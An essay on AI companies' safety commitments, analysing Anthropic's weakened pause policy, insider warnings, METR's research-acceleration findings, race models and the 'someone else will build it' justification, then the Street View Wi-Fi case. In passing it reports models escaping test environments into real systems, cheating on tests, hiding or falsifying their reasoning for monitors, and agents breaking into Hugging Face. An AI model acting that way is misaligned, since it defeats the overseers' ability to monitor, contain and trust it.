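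The timing of the revision suggests a justification more than a rationalization, because Anthropic published its reasons with the change and before it had reached the levels where the old rule would have been most burdensome. The revision looks less like a justification when judged by whether evidence could change the decision. In 2023, a finding that one of Anthropic's own models was dangerous could have been enough to stop the company. Stopping now also requires a finding about its competitors, whose models it can't inspect. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether the conditions held.

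Barkett and colleagues' test also points towards drift, because Anthropic itself cited competition and politics as reasons to weaken the rule. The only finding it cited from safety research was that its tests were inconclusive. Under the old policy, Anthropic had treated inconclusive results as a reason to add safeguards, so they are an odd reason to weaken the rule.

The new policy contains some constraints. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Staff can read the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It lists three more versions in April and May, and another took effect in July.

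### Holding back Mythos, then releasing its equal

In April 2026, about six weeks after the February revision, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their own software, in a programme it called Project Glasswing.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger Anthropic cited was therefore at least partly real. The restriction cost the company sales, but it also signalled to potential customers how powerful the model was.

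On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This lets most people use the stronger model for ordinary work, but it protects other people only if the software detects dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

About two months passed between the restricted and the general release. Restricting access first may have been sensible, since organizations with early access could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. But two months is a short time for large organizations to repair old software, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to wait longer. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in the same month. These facts are consistent with either a planned sequence or a hurried one, but in both cases Anthropic delayed and restricted the technology rather than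 abandoning it.

Anthropic's other delays are harder to assess. During the summer its models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and the company paused some tests while it added monitoring. In November a spokesperson said the company had also delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow for more security on a recent model. Outsiders can't tell whether that delay was a serious sacrifice without knowing how long it lasted.

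### Staff who share the fear and disagree about the answer

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February 2026 that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned that month and warned of risks. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause eight days later, but there is no public evidence that the resignations and this decision were connected.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on social media that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand but were "locked in a race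 to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon was describing the founding argument as an insider. He accepted much of its account of the danger but disagreed that the danger justified taking part in the race.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior employees who stayed then supported parts of what the departing researcher had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He thought researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

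Hubinger's number is a personal judgement that no experiment could have produced, but it isn't unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

Marks's explanation of why companies continue is more revealing because he named commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors. The 2023 document briefly mentions that competitive races could lead companies or countries to release untrustworthy systems, but it doesn't present commercial pressure as a reason for Anthropic's own choices. By September the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Its mission and the prospect of wealth may both be sincere motives, but outsiders can't tell which one led to a decision that both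 favour.

These cases are unusual for internal warnings because people at every level agreed on the danger, yet the work continued. Hubinger and Marks had the attention of their superiors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called that month for the whole industry to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had asked for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. At NASA, by contrast, the warning stopped partway up the chain.

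In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them. Sources also said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

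Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future models inside the companies. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The point about internal models is correct, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype showed at Hugging Face. But it also supports the employees who wanted to stop training, because withholding a model from customers is not enough if it can be dangerous before anyone outside has used it.

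The article relies on anonymous sources and covers two companies together, so it can't show how common these doubts are at Anthropic. Public statements by Hubinger and Marks make it more plausible that the doubts are widespread.

### Twice as fast

By then, staff who worried about the pace of research had some measurements to support them. METR, which also examined OpenAI's breach, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A small team looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

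METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other laboratories. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

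Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a larger change in how researchers work. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) If capability grows through computing power at rate *c* and through better methods at rate *s*, overall progress is *c* + *s*. To double that without faster growth in computing power, methods must improve at 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times the old rate. If *c* is between *s*/2 and *s*, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

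Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the improvement in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes a two- to threefold improvement in methods, which implies a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but this adds only limited support because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had made this criticism in May, when it found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

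METR disclosed in its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are consistent with the company's practice since 2023 of not publishing capabilities research, and they also protect valuable trade secrets. But they conflict with the job Anthropic gave itself in a pessimistic scenario, which was to show the world as much evidence of danger as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the investigation at all and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted evidence.

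### The August risk report

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of research speed caused by AI as an early warning. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just under two, and the company thought that number was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

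The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate but misleading about certainty. A difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the range of error in any such measurement, and readers of the public report couldn't know how close the company thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's more important conclusion, that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

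Under the July version of the policy, the threshold was met if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's study, thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

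In the February policy, Anthropic had promised that at this point it would do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and get outside review of its risk reports, but it had not promised to stop. If the February conditions still apply, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor at the same level is careful. Neither condition is likely to be met, because OpenAI also has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones, and its own employees doubt that it can control them.

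## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

When Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, its main reason was that less careful rivals would carry on without it. That is a form of the inevitability argument, which usually runs three claims together:

- Somebody will build this, whatever we do.
- Our abstaining would change nothing.
- It is better for us to build it than for somebody else to.

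A company can't consistently claim both that its restraint would be pointless and that its participation makes the world safer. If it is better for that company to build a product than for another to do so, then its abstaining must change something. Each claim also needs its own evidence. Even if somebody is sure to build the product eventually, one company's restraint can change when the product arrives, how many people it reaches and what safeguards it has.

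### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could say the same. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from a killer, but people who judge actions by their results have difficulty refuting it.

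Asking "What if everybody did that?" doesn't refute the argument that someone else will build it anyway. The philosopher David Lyons argued that the question must describe the situation fully. Here it becomes "What if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take it?", and the answer is the same as for one scientist.

Glover discussed harms that are each too small to notice. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

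A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics class, objected that a person's contribution to a harm can be too small to make the act wrong, as with one resident's contribution to Los Angeles's air pollution. This objection gives little support to a leading AI laboratory, which is one of a handful of competitors and creates a large share of the pressure on the others.

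Glover's rule about shares covers harms that grow by degrees, but not all-or-nothing results such as an election, where he accepted that a vote has no direct effect unless it tips the outcome. Kagan (2011) and other philosophers reply that people seldom know in advance whether they will tip it. If one laboratory's withdrawal had a 5% chance of causing a joint pause, the withdrawal would be worth 5% of the pause's value. Critics answer that the real chance may be far smaller than such estimates suggest.

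Glover thought the most promising reply was to look for effects the scientist had left out. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, and he can campaign against weapons work without seeming a hypocrite. His refusal may also make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. When one person's choice influences the next person's, the effects can build on each other in what Glover called a spiral, as when people abandon a currency because others are doing so.

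Glover conceded that these effects are not always decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job. But he noted that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and a leading laboratory is much more like Russell. When Anthropic weakened its policy, outsiders immediately asked why any rival should keep a stricter one.

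Some people refuse to do what they think is wrong, whatever the consequences. Glover named their principle after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired such people but distrusted the principle, because others may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong.

### What the company would have to know

Governments use the same argument to defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen answers that the existence of other willing suppliers is not enough. An exporter would also need to know how much those suppliers would sell, when, at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. Even a slightly lower price leaves the regime with money for more weapons. Customers usually have some reason to choose one supplier over another, so Christensen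 thinks an exporter should presume that its sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise.

In 2015 the British government licensed a company to sell unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment to Hong Kong. Since the government didn't know how much would be sold, it could hardly claim to know that the sales would make no difference.

Christensen also distinguishes between exporters that sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference and exporters that would sell either way. This is a good test for technology firms. If a company would have built the product without a rival, citing the rival's plans is a rationalization, even if the company describes them accurately.

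A company that claims "it is better for us to build it" must also show that it can reduce the harm. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a similar argument from British politicians, who have defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying the sales put Britain in a position to limit the harm the Saudis do. That argument works only if the seller keeps some influence after the sale. Google gave up most of its influence when it signed the Nimbus contract.

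### How much harm a careful company must displace

If a careless rival has an 80% chance of building a product that would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 80 units. A careful company can build a version that does 60 units. If the harms are additive and the company displaces a share *d* of the rival's expected harm, the total is 60 + 80(1 − *d*). Building the careful version therefore reduces expected harm only if *d* is more than 75%.

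The careful company could displace harm by taking the rival's customers or persuading the rival to adopt better safeguards. But its entry could also make the rival more likely to go ahead. If that probability, *p*, rises to 0.95, the rival's expected harm before displacement is 95, and the careful company must displace more than 75/95 of it, or about 79%, to reduce total expected harm. Although its product is 40% less harmful than the rival's, the company increases total harm if it enters the market without displacing any of the rival's.

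The calculation changes for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because its harm can't be counted twice. If the figures are treated as probabilities, the rival has an 80% chance of causing the catastrophe and the careful company has a 60% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.8(1 − *d*)).

| Assumptions | Share of the rival's expected harm or risk that entry must displace |
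|---|---|
| Harms add up, *p* stays at 0.8 | 75% |
| Harms add up, *p* rises to 0.95 | 79% |
| One catastrophe, risks of 80% and 60% | 37.5% |
| One catastrophe, risks of 8% and 6% | 73% |

The 37.5% threshold is low because the catastrophe was probably going to happen anyway. When the risks are smaller, the two companies would rarely both cause it, so simple addition gives nearly the right answer.

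The first company to succeed might also be able to stop everyone else. In that case, somebody is certain to build the product if the careful company enters the race. Expected harm then falls below 80 units only if the careful company has more than a 50% chance of finishing first. If the race makes the rival careless enough to do 110 units of harm instead of 100, the careful company needs more than a 60% chance.

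One party can displace another most easily when there is room for only one. Glover's scientist fills the only vacancy, so he keeps his replacement out completely. The Canadian company Talisman gave in to human rights campaigners and sold its stake in a Sudanese oil venture, and an Indian company less susceptible to such pressure bought it. The number of AI companies isn't fixed, and Anthropic's entry removed neither OpenAI nor Google. Anthropic therefore has to displace harm mainly by influencing its rivals. The safety frameworks they adopted after its own are some evidence that it has done so, but they fall far short of showing a 75% reduction.

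### The unilateralist's curse

Several companies with good intentions can still produce a bad release if any of them can act alone. Suppose that releasing a model would be a mistake, and that each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five companies and 65% with ten. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

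"The Unilateralist's Curse" assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about the facts. Real companies also want to win, which makes a mistaken release more likely. But laboratories that use similar tests and hire each other's staff will tend to make the same errors, so the risk of a mistaken release grows more slowly as the number of laboratories increases.

The unilateralist's curse supports the prediction that somebody will build the technology, but it also gives each company a reason to wait. The company that goes first is likely to be the one with the most favourable view of the risks, and an unusually favourable view is more likely than most to be wrong. A company that alone thinks a release is safe should therefore give some weight to the others' caution, although it may still be right. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google and Anthropic were holding back their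 chatbots, and the worst harms that staff at Google and Microsoft had predicted did not visibly follow in the first months.

### What the race models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman devised a well-known model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity, or how much the developer minds losing.

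Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own to just below *s* − Δ. It gains by doing so if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is how bad it is to lose to a rival. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At that limit, with a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the winner has an 80% chance of disaster. If losing is only half as bad (*e* = 0.5), the chance falls to 60%.

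In the model, a company that enters the race to make it safer can have the opposite effect. If it catches up with the leader, it reduces the lead, and whoever wins will be less careful. The model is very simple, however, because developers choose only once and race to a single finish line.

*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who skip safety precautions move faster and avoid their cost, but face a greater risk of disaster the more often they do so. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which fits a company ruining its own reputation but not a catastrophe that hits everyone.

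In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so, and less often when they were ahead. These findings came from exploratory analyses, and a game is a poor model of how executives make decisions, but Google behaved in much the same way after ChatGPT came out.

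Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy a technology that could ruin both of them. Suppose that going first is worth 50, going second is worth nothing, and each player expects to lose 70 from a possible catastrophe, whoever deploys first. Going first is then worth −20 and going second −70. If the expected loss rises to 700, the values become −650 and −700, so going first is still better by 50. Because the expected loss is the same in either position, its size doesn't change the choice, and both players deploy even though they would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

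Tan also discusses "benevolent preemption", in which a player deploys first to keep a more dangerous rival from doing so. If that player thinks its own risk of causing a catastrophe is 6% and its rival's is 10%, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out of its decision, and a worse one gives it a stronger reason to hurry. But each player can believe the other is more dangerous, and then both hurry. Jacob Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff fits this pattern.

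The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, so the model can't be used to prove that the technology is inevitable. If waiting makes it less likely that anyone deploys, then the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to wait. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the race has already begun. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, look at players deciding before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

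Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a finished model after the attack on Hugging Face. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction, although the first pause lasted only two weeks.

### How long restraint lasted

Other companies eventually built the face search that Google held back. FindFace appeared five years after Google's announcement, and Clearview was selling to American police after about eight years. Google's restraint doesn't account for all of that delay, since small companies probably had to wait for better neural networks. Google may even have shortened the delay, because its researchers published FaceNet the year before FindFace came out.

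The replacements also reached fewer people. FindFace searched one social network, and Clearview mostly served the police. If Google or Facebook had added face search to its ordinary products, hundreds of millions of people could have used it on strangers. Abstaining therefore made a considerable difference, even though others did build the technology, as predicted.

Google could have argued that its version would have been more careful than Clearview's, and it probably would have been. But to reduce the total harm, Google would have had to take most of Clearview's customers, and a search that protected people who hadn't consented would not have given the police what they wanted.

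Google's departure from Project Maven changed much less, because the Pentagon was determined to continue the project and Palantir took over the work.

The chatbots of 2023 show more clearly who was following whom. By November 2022, Google had kept its chatbot from the public for more than two years, and Anthropic had kept Claude back for several months. Google changed its plans within nine days of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT. Google could truthfully say that a competitor had gone first. OpenAI had less reason to say that someone else was about to, since Google and Anthropic were both waiting. Microsoft was already planning a chatbot, but it relied on OpenAI's models, so it was hardly an independent rival. OpenAI's launch made others more likely to build, which raised *p* in the worked example.

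Sam Schillace's claim that the first company becomes the long-term winner also looks doubtful. Google launched its chatbot 16 weeks after ChatGPT, and by December 2025 its models powered a chatbot for all American defence personnel. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that going first may bring no advantage in AI. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. If a company loses little by launching late, fear of a rival is a poor reason to skip a test.

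### Limits that rivals would share

Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem in which companies would prefer everyone to be careful but each fears being careful alone. They expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating.

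In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models, using perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

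Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Disclosing such valuable information makes the proposal more credible than a general call to slow down.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each further step. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

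Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss measures only the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning in which models learn skills such as writing code. A limit on loss would therefore encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which could be a serious drawback because it can also reward models for cheating on tests.

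In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes other measurements, including how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If its rivals did the same, Anthropic could better judge whether the conditions about competitors in its policy hold.

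By 4 December two companies had published figures but had announced no shared limit. A laboratory that stopped on its own would still risk falling behind. A limit shared only by American companies would not cover Chinese ones, which defenders of racing often name as the rivals who won't stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies that hurry could create the race they cite as their reason.

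OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A company that cares more about careful development than about winning should do this. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever judged a rival to qualify.

### The antitrust dispute

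Competition law makes cooperation harder. A joint pause would be an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, and exchanging sensitive information can also cause legal trouble. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case may deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for sharing safety information.

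On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests he didn't think the companies were already free to make an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

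Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead suggests both new legislation and guidance. An exemption would give companies more certainty, but they could use a broad one to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals.

Pachocki's plan might reduce the legal risk because each laboratory would adopt the limits separately, but a court could still infer an agreement from matching promises. The law on agreements between competitors does not prevent a company from stopping on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

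## Good purpose, public data, later fixes and unproven harm: when each justification holds

A company that says somebody else will build a product anyway is making a claim about its rivals. The other common justifications are claims about the product itself, and the company can usually check those better than anyone else. The reasons companies gave when they decided to go ahead were often different from the ones they gave later:

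| Case | Warning | Reason given then | Reason given later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on Meta's glasses | An internal document noted "safety and privacy risks" | It would set the glasses apart from rivals | It helps blind people and people who forget names | Meta removed the code but is still considering a narrower version |
| Google's Nimbus contract | Google could not see or control what the customer did | Revenue, and credibility with military customers | Nimbus is ordinary commercial cloud computing | Google has little power to leave |
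| Uber's test cars | Frequent damage, poor training, one operator per car | No known reply to the warning | False alarms, radar interference and a simpler tablet | A car killed Elaine Herzberg |
| Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters | Experts expected "severe impacts" | Demand, "no data" on harm, and dislike of paternalism | A full ban would be paternalistic | Most of the filters lasted until 2025 |
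| Google's Bard | Two reviewers advised against the launch | Google had to move faster after ChatGPT | It was a limited experiment | Bard gave false answers, but the worst predictions did not visibly come true in the first months |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Two employees said monitoring was inadequate | The tests had to be quick so that models could come out on time | OpenAI takes every concern seriously and is improving | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
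| Anthropic's models | Its own leaders and staff feared a catastrophe | A careful company at the front can influence the others | Pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause |

It is suspicious when a company changes its reason for going ahead, but the later reason can still be a good one. Giving a reason early and keeping to it, as Mark Zuckerberg did with Instagram's filters, does not make that reason good.

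### Good purpose

Almost every useful product hurts somebody. Ambulances sometimes run people over, but banning them for that reason would kill far more people than it saved. People who go without a good product are harmed too, though they rarely know it and reporters don't interview them.

Companies tend to misapply this argument by judging a whole product when they are really choosing between versions of it. Suppose a product does 100 units of good and 30 of harm, but would do 95 units of good and 5 of harm without one risky feature. That feature adds 5 units of good and 25 of harm, so the company should leave it out, even though the product does more good than harm with it.

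It matters whether the benefit requires the risky feature. Uber's purpose was to save lives on the roads, but that didn't require operators to work alone. Blind people may need glasses that recognize their friends, but Meta could sell those without letting every wearer identify strangers. Clearview's justification is stronger, because only a very broad database was likely to contain the trade-fair photograph that showed the abuser. OpenAI had to switch off some protections for its hacking tests, but it didn't have to leave out the monitoring it used elsewhere.

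It also matters whether the people at risk would benefit. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation stands to gain from it, but Herzberg was crossing a road and had not agreed to any risk. Under the Nimbus contract, Google is paid to supply Israel with software, while the advisers' warning was about Palestinians in the West Bank. Clearview is again a mixed case, since anyone in its database could be the victim of a crime that it helps to solve. But each person's share of that benefit is small, and a man who spends six days in jail for somebody else's theft bears a large part of the harm.

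A product can be justified even if some of the people it puts at risk don't benefit from it. Ambulances, for example, endanger other road users to help patients. But the company is a poor judge of whether the benefit justifies the risk, because it receives much of the benefit and little of the harm. This applies to Anthropic as well. A catastrophe would kill people who had never used Claude. Those people might also benefit from a cure for a disease, but only Anthropic's staff and investors own shares in the company.

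### Public data and the Street View cars

The argument for using public data is that hiding information anyone can already get protects nobody and makes useful services worse. This is a good argument for a search engine that copies a shop's opening hours, but Google's Street View project shows that a company can also apply it to cases where it is much weaker.

Google launched Street View in the United States in 2007, using cars that photographed the streets for its maps. The cars also had antennas that recorded the name, hardware number and signal strength of each Wi-Fi network they passed. This list was valuable because phones can use it to estimate their location from nearby networks. Besides this list, the cars stored whatever was travelling over unencrypted networks at that moment (payload data), including emails, passwords and documents. Google collected about 600 gigabytes of data from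 Wi-Fi networks in more than 30 countries, according to the court opinion attached to Google's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2014).

The software came from an engineer who worked on Street View as a side project. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, called him Engineer Doe in its investigation. In October 2006 he gave the whole team a design document noting that Google would log payload data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*. He hoped the data might be useful in other Google products.

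Doe had thought about privacy. The document mentioned the worry that Google would record what people were doing along with enough data to "precisely triangulate their position at a given time", as quoted in International Business Times' *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data*. Doe dismissed this worry because a car would not be near anyone for long and Google would not show the raw data to its users. Both reasons are weak. A car can record a password in a moment, and the password's owner may object to Google having it even if nobody else sees it. But Doe also wrote himself a reminder to discuss privacy with one of Google's product lawyers.

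*Google's Wardriving* (2012), a blog post about the case, complains that no one made sure this conversation took place. It says Doe thought more about the legal and ethical issues than most programmers would have, and it blames his managers. One senior manager said he had approved the document before Doe wrote it. The others said they hadn't read it.

Doe had told two engineers about the payload data, one of them a senior manager. According to an FCC passage quoted in the German magazine Computerwoche, another engineer checked the code line by line for bugs, one modified it and five installed it in the cars. Managers and other staff on the project still "uniformly asserted" that they hadn't known. That is possible, since someone looking for syntax errors may never ask what a program is for. The privacy concern had reached people who could act on it, but apparently nobody who read the document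 saw a problem.

Doe once searched the data for frequently visited websites and asked a colleague who worked on search whether this was useful. The colleague said it had "no use or value". The location project did not need the data either, as the FCC pointed out in a release quoted by the blog FCC Forms (2012). Google was therefore taking a risk with other people's emails for no benefit.

### Google's explanations and the FCC's findings

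Dark Reading's *FCC slaps Google with a $25,000 fine for obstructing its investigation* shows how Google's account changed as regulators asked more questions. In April 2010 Google's privacy lawyer wrote that "Google does not collect or store payload data", but in May the company admitted that it did. Google (2010) called this "a mistake" and described the software as sampling "publicly broadcast" Wi-Fi data. It expected to have only fragments, because the cars kept moving and their equipment changed channels about five times a second. By October it had conceded that it had captured some entire emails and passwords.

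The FCC reported in April 2012 that the collection came from "a deliberate software design decision" by one employee. Google may have been sincere in calling the collection a mistake if its leaders didn't know about it, but the software did what its author intended.

The FCC fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the investigation and took no action over the collection itself. Google welcomed this as a conclusion "that we did not break the law". But the FCC said that it had no clear precedent for applying the Communications Act to Wi-Fi, and that "significant factual questions" remained open because Doe had invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

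Regulators in Canada, France, Britain, Spain, South Korea and New Zealand were less hesitant. They found that Google had broken their countries' data protection laws, according to EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*. France fined Google €100,000. In the United States, Google later agreed to pay $7 million to settle with the attorneys general of 38 states and the District of Columbia.

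### Joffe v. Google

People whose networks Google had recorded sued under the federal Wiretap Act. The Act forbids intercepting electronic communications but makes an exception for those "readily accessible to the general public". It also generally treats a "radio communication" as readily accessible unless the sender has scrambled or encrypted it. Google argued that Wi-Fi uses radio waves and these networks were unencrypted, so anyone could lawfully collect what people sent over them.

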